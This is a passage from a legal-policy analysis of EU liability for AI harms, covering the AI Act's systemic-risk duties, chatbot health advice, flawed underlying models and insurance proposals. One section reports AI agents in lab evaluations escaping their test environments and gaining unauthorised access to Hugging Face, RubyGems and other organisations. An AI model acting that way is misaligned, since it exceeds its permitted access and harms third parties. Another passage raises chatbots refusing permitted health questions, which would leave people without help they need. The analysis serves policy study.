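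There is little public evidence on what laboratories tell the companies that build on their models, partly because the contracts are confidential. Schnurr reports that these companies are already asking their suppliers to clarify the high-risk duties, which suggests the companies don't have enough information yet.

Public disclosure is only a rough guide to what builders receive, because a laboratory may tell paying customers more than it publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on how much they publish about their leading models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although changes to the criteria and to the list of companies explain some of the drop. Companies were particularly secretive about training data, which builders need to know about to look for bias, and about training computation,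 which fine-tuners need to know to work out whether they have become providers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can find out whether builders can use the documentation, and doing so could improve matters well before the high-risk duties begin.

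Even complete test results for a model may be a poor guide to how an application performs in use. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave three language models ten descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess the same problems, some with one of the models and some with whatever they would normally use at home. People with a model identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than those without one. Often they gave the model too little information or did not act on a correct suggestion.

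The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The gap would probably also be smaller for software that sends complete CVs in a fixed format. Still, a builder that relied on the laboratory figure of 94.9 percent would have badly misjudged the risk to its users.

Combining systems creates similar problems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. After an update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, the alarm system may perform worse because its developers tested it with the old estimates. Each provider could still truthfully report that its own system had passed its tests.

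The recruitment firm therefore has to test its complete product, with real recruiters, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. It can do this only if the laboratory announces changes in advance and keeps the old version running long enough for a comparison. Annex XII lists neither, so the firm should put both in the written agreement.

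## Who pays when general-purpose models and agents cause unforeseen harm

Nobody can test everything a powerful general-purpose model might do, even though a recruitment firm can test how it ranks CVs. The AI Act therefore gives the developers of the most capable models their own safety duties, which apply whatever customers use the models for. Like the Act's duties for high-risk systems, these duties give an injured person no right to compensation.

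### Safety duties for the most capable models

These duties apply to models with systemic risk, whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm that spreads through the many products built on them. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models. Article 55 requires the provider to do four things:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
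2. Assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary. Most leading laboratories signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not follow the Code must show the AI Office that it meets the duties in some other way.

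A laboratory that signs the safety chapter sets criteria in advance for how much risk it will accept. It must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. By the time it releases the model, it must send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code often also requires tests by independent outsiders. The AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

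The Code largely matches the deadlines for a first incident report on high-risk systems, but adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, whereas Article 73 sets no date for a complete report. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A victim's lawyer might still use the facts in the report.

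| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Mainly the intended purpose | The model's capabilities |
| Risks the provider must assess | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, even of one person | Large-scale harm in the EU |
| Where the details are | In the Act and harmonised standards | Mostly in a voluntary code |
| Human oversight and logs of operation | Required | Not expressly required |
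| Main supervisor | Usually a national authority | The AI Office |
| When authorities can enforce the duties | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since 2 August 2026 |

Article 55 helps an injured person less than the high-risk duties do. There may be no log of the answer that harmed her. A court is also less likely to presume a defect from a breach of Article 55, because its duties address dangers to society as a whole. She would have to argue that they also protect individuals from the kind of injury she suffered.

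The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, have the model restricted or recalled. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission used its first requests to ask some developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it.

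### Injured by a chatbot's advice

In *KRONE* (C-65/20), the Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper containing incorrect health advice was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the printed paper was only its medium. An Austrian newspaper had printed a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain, with instructions to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher for €4,400. The Court added that other forms of liability, such as fault liability, could still apply.

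The revised Product Liability Directive covers software but excludes information. If a man with a sore knee is injured by following a chatbot's mistaken advice, he has to show that the injury came from the software and not just from the information it gave him. The outcome could therefore depend on how the error arose.

| How the chatbot came to say "hours" | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| It accurately quoted a website that said "hours" | Information, as in *KRONE* |
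| It summarised a website that said "minutes" and got the unit wrong | Output of defective software |
| It wrote the advice without consulting a source | Probably output of defective software, but open to dispute |

A chatbot produces its answer by processing the man's question, while a newspaper only carries what a person wrote. The laboratory could still object that in all three cases the man was hurt by following words, and it seems odd to treat a chatbot more strictly than a publisher, who would not be liable under the Directive for printing the same sentence in a book. But if the exclusion covered everything software expresses in words, the makers of a navigation app or a dosage calculator might also escape liability for dangerous mistakes, which would defeat much of the purpose of including software.

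A federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by a mother over her son's suicide after he had used a chatbot app. The judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. The ruling does not bind European courts. Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, held a seminar on harm to young users, *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), which found gaps in EU law.

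Even if the answer counts as software output, the man must show that the chatbot was defective. Suppose his lawyer asks the same version the question 1,000 times and gets "hours" three times. The laboratory would say that its chatbot is right 99.7 percent of the time, but if 200,000 people a year ask this question, about 600 would get the dangerous answer. A court would probably also consider whether the laboratory could have made the software check times and doses before showing them. A general warning to consult a doctor would not excuse a defect, although a court could reduce the damages if he ignored severe pain for hours.

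The AI Act adds little here. A chatbot not intended for health advice is unlikely to count as high-risk on health grounds, and a single injury such as the burnt knee is not a systemic risk. If the injury is serious, a laboratory that follows the Code must report it within 15 days of learning of it.

Under fault law, the man would have to show carelessness, for instance that the laboratory knew its model confused units of time and released it anyway. Without such evidence, he would have to rely on product liability, and his claim could succeed only if the court treated the answer as more than information.

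### When the model beneath an application is flawed

Finding someone to sue is easier when a model causes an injury through another company's product. Suppose the company in the earlier examples built its emergency-call software on a laboratory's model. After an update, the model treats breathlessness as a sign of exercise, the software ranks a man with a blood clot in his lung last, and he dies.

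The family can sue the software company for the whole loss, and probably also the laboratory, as the supplier of a defective component. A model that the software cannot work without fits the Directive's definition of a component, which includes intangible items and digital services but does not mention AI models.

The laboratory has a defence if the fault lay in how the software company designed its product. It could argue that the model was never suitable for medical emergencies and that the company should have tested the update. This argument is convincing if the model works as described and the company chose the wrong model for its product, but much weaker if the update made the model worse at interpreting ordinary language. In countries that keep the development-risk defence, the laboratory may also argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw.

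Once the family has been compensated, the two companies have to divide the cost. Suppose the damages are €600,000 and a court finds the laboratory 70 percent responsible. The contract caps what the laboratory owes its customer at one year's fees, here €120,000.

| Whom the family sues | Software company finally pays | Laboratory finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, if the cap is valid | €480,000 | €120,000 |
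| Software company, if the cap is invalid | €180,000 | €420,000 |
| Laboratory | €180,000 | €420,000 |

The family's choice can therefore shift €300,000 between the companies, although it makes no difference to the family. A laboratory can protect itself further with an indemnity clause requiring the customer to reimburse it for claims by third parties. If the clause is valid, the small company may have to pay for a flaw it could neither see nor fix. Apart from the Directive's rule for small software suppliers, national contract law governs such recourse. German courts, for example, can strike down unfair standard terms in contracts between businesses.

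If the software company is insolvent, the family can still recover everything from the laboratory, unless the model is non-commercial open-source software.

If such a flaw causes credit scoring software to overcharge a borrower, she has to rely on fault law and may not know which company was careless. The lender can blame the software company, which can blame the laboratory. To sue the laboratory in Germany, she would probably need a protective statute, and Article 55 is a poor candidate because it deals with systemic risk.

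### Agents that left their test environments

In the third case, the victim is another company. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents it had been running in an internal evaluation, built on two of its models, one of them unreleased (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, and by September the company had reported a fourth incident. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins during tests of their models.

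OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident but not of two others, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum. Independent researchers revealed the other in September, reporting that OpenAI's agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

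The Act may not have required a report in every case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the listed harms, such as serious harm to property, and an agent can enter a company's systems without causing any of them. The Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches helps, but it applies only to serious breaches and binds only companies that signed the Code.

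Companies like Hugging Face cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, because only natural persons can. A private user whose photos were lost in a break-in would also have difficulty claiming if the model was unreleased, because the Directive covers only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. Putting a product into service means its first commercial use in the EU, and a test on servers in California is unlikely to count.

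That leaves fault law. Suppose an agent being tested in California enters the systems of a small German company. The company spends €300,000 investigating and restoring its servers and loses €200,000 in sales while they are offline. German law would normally apply.

The company could argue that the laboratory was negligent in running a capable hacking agent in a test environment with an open internet connection. It has a reasonable claim for the cost of repairing data on its servers if a court treats the altered data as damage to property. Its claim for lost sales is less certain, particularly if the agent altered nothing and the company shut its systems down as a precaution. German law also protects a business as such, but only against interference directed at it. The criminal laws against hacking are protective statutes, but they require intent, and the laboratory never intended the break-in.

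In France the company could recover both sums if it proved fault. It might not need to prove fault, because Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes people liable without fault for damage caused by things in their custody. Whether software counts as such a thing is unsettled.

In either country, the laboratory holds the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents, so the victims have more evidence than most claimants do. A company that notices only strange traffic on its servers may never learn whose agent caused it, because Article 55 requires the laboratory to inform authorities but not victims.

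### The Commission's inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also asked whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

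The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiries as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that term means a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in hardly fits that definition.

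The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from a model's "development", and that the duty would have little meaning if it began only at release. Commissioner Virkkunen says the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Commission's argument is strongest for a model already on the EU market, because the exemption covers only testing before that point. For an unreleased model, the Act's wording more clearly supports the laboratories.

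A fine would not compensate the victims, but a published decision that a laboratory had failed to contain its agents could help them prove negligence.

### The debate in October 2026

The incidents revived the dispute over the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovation. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

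Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. She worries that more regulation would leave European developers further behind American and Chinese ones. A few days earlier, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) noted that Virkkunen had also repeatedly said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

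The centre-right was divided, however. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime with compulsory testing, incident notification and liability requirements. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the withdrawal on national governments' reluctance and said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

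Síkela's claim is true, but the aspects it refers to do not cover a company whose systems someone else's agent has entered. Virkkunen may be right that the Act gives the AI Office enough power to make laboratories contain their agents, but that power does not compensate the victim of a break-in that happens anyway. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, made this point in an interview before the debate. Kokalari's worry about competitiveness is a better objection, because it concerns what new liability would cost.

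### What the proposals would change

The table applies the main proposals to the three cases.

| Proposal | Harmful chatbot advice | Flaw in the underlying model | Agent under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revive the withdrawn directive | Little help, because its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems | Earlier access to evidence if the application is high-risk | Little help, because the victim must still prove fault |
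| Strict liability for the most capable models | The victim need not prove a defect | The laboratory pays even if it was careful | The victim need only prove the break-in and the loss, if the law covers companies and testing |
| Compulsory insurance | Little change, because large laboratories can usually pay | The victim gets paid even if the software company is insolvent | No change unless the victim already has a claim |

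Reviving the directive would be the easiest option but would achieve the least. It would have covered claims by companies, but its presumption of a causal link would not remove the German company's main difficulties of proving fault and recovering its financial losses.

Strict liability would change the third case most. Suppose a safer test environment costs a laboratory €5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a break-in from 10 to 1 percent, and a break-in causes €100 million of damage. The safer environment then prevents an average of €9 million of damage a year, so it is worth building. But if victims can recover only a quarter of their losses under fault law, the environment saves the laboratory €2.25 million a year in compensation, less than it costs. Under strict liability for the full loss, the laboratory would save money by building it.

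Strict liability fits chatbot advice badly. A laboratory would have to pay whenever an answer contributed to an injury, even if any doctor would have said the same at the time. It might then make its chatbot refuse health questions, which would hurt people who cannot easily see a doctor. For flawed models, strict liability could make the companies that build on them less careful, unless the laboratory can recover money from those that used its model badly. A sensible law would therefore limit strict liability to agents that enter or damage other people's systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

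To work, such a law would have to cover unreleased models, as van Sparrentak proposes, and companies' financial losses. A laboratory could not avoid it by moving tests out of the EU, provided the law applied wherever the damage occurred. A greater danger is that laboratories may conceal break-ins if they must pay for every one. Higher damages for concealed incidents would discourage this, but only if somebody else can trace the agent.

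Compulsory insurance would help the family of the man with the blood clot most, but small companies might not be able to afford it. In the earlier examples, the call software causes four deaths a year at a single dispatch centre. If each death led to €600,000 in damages, an insurer would have to charge the company at least €2.4 million a year to cover that one centre, which is 30 percent of the company's €8 million turnover. Fewer claims would succeed, but insurers have little experience from which to estimate how many. They might exclude the most serious risks or refuse cover, and a duty to insure would then effectively ban the sale of the software.
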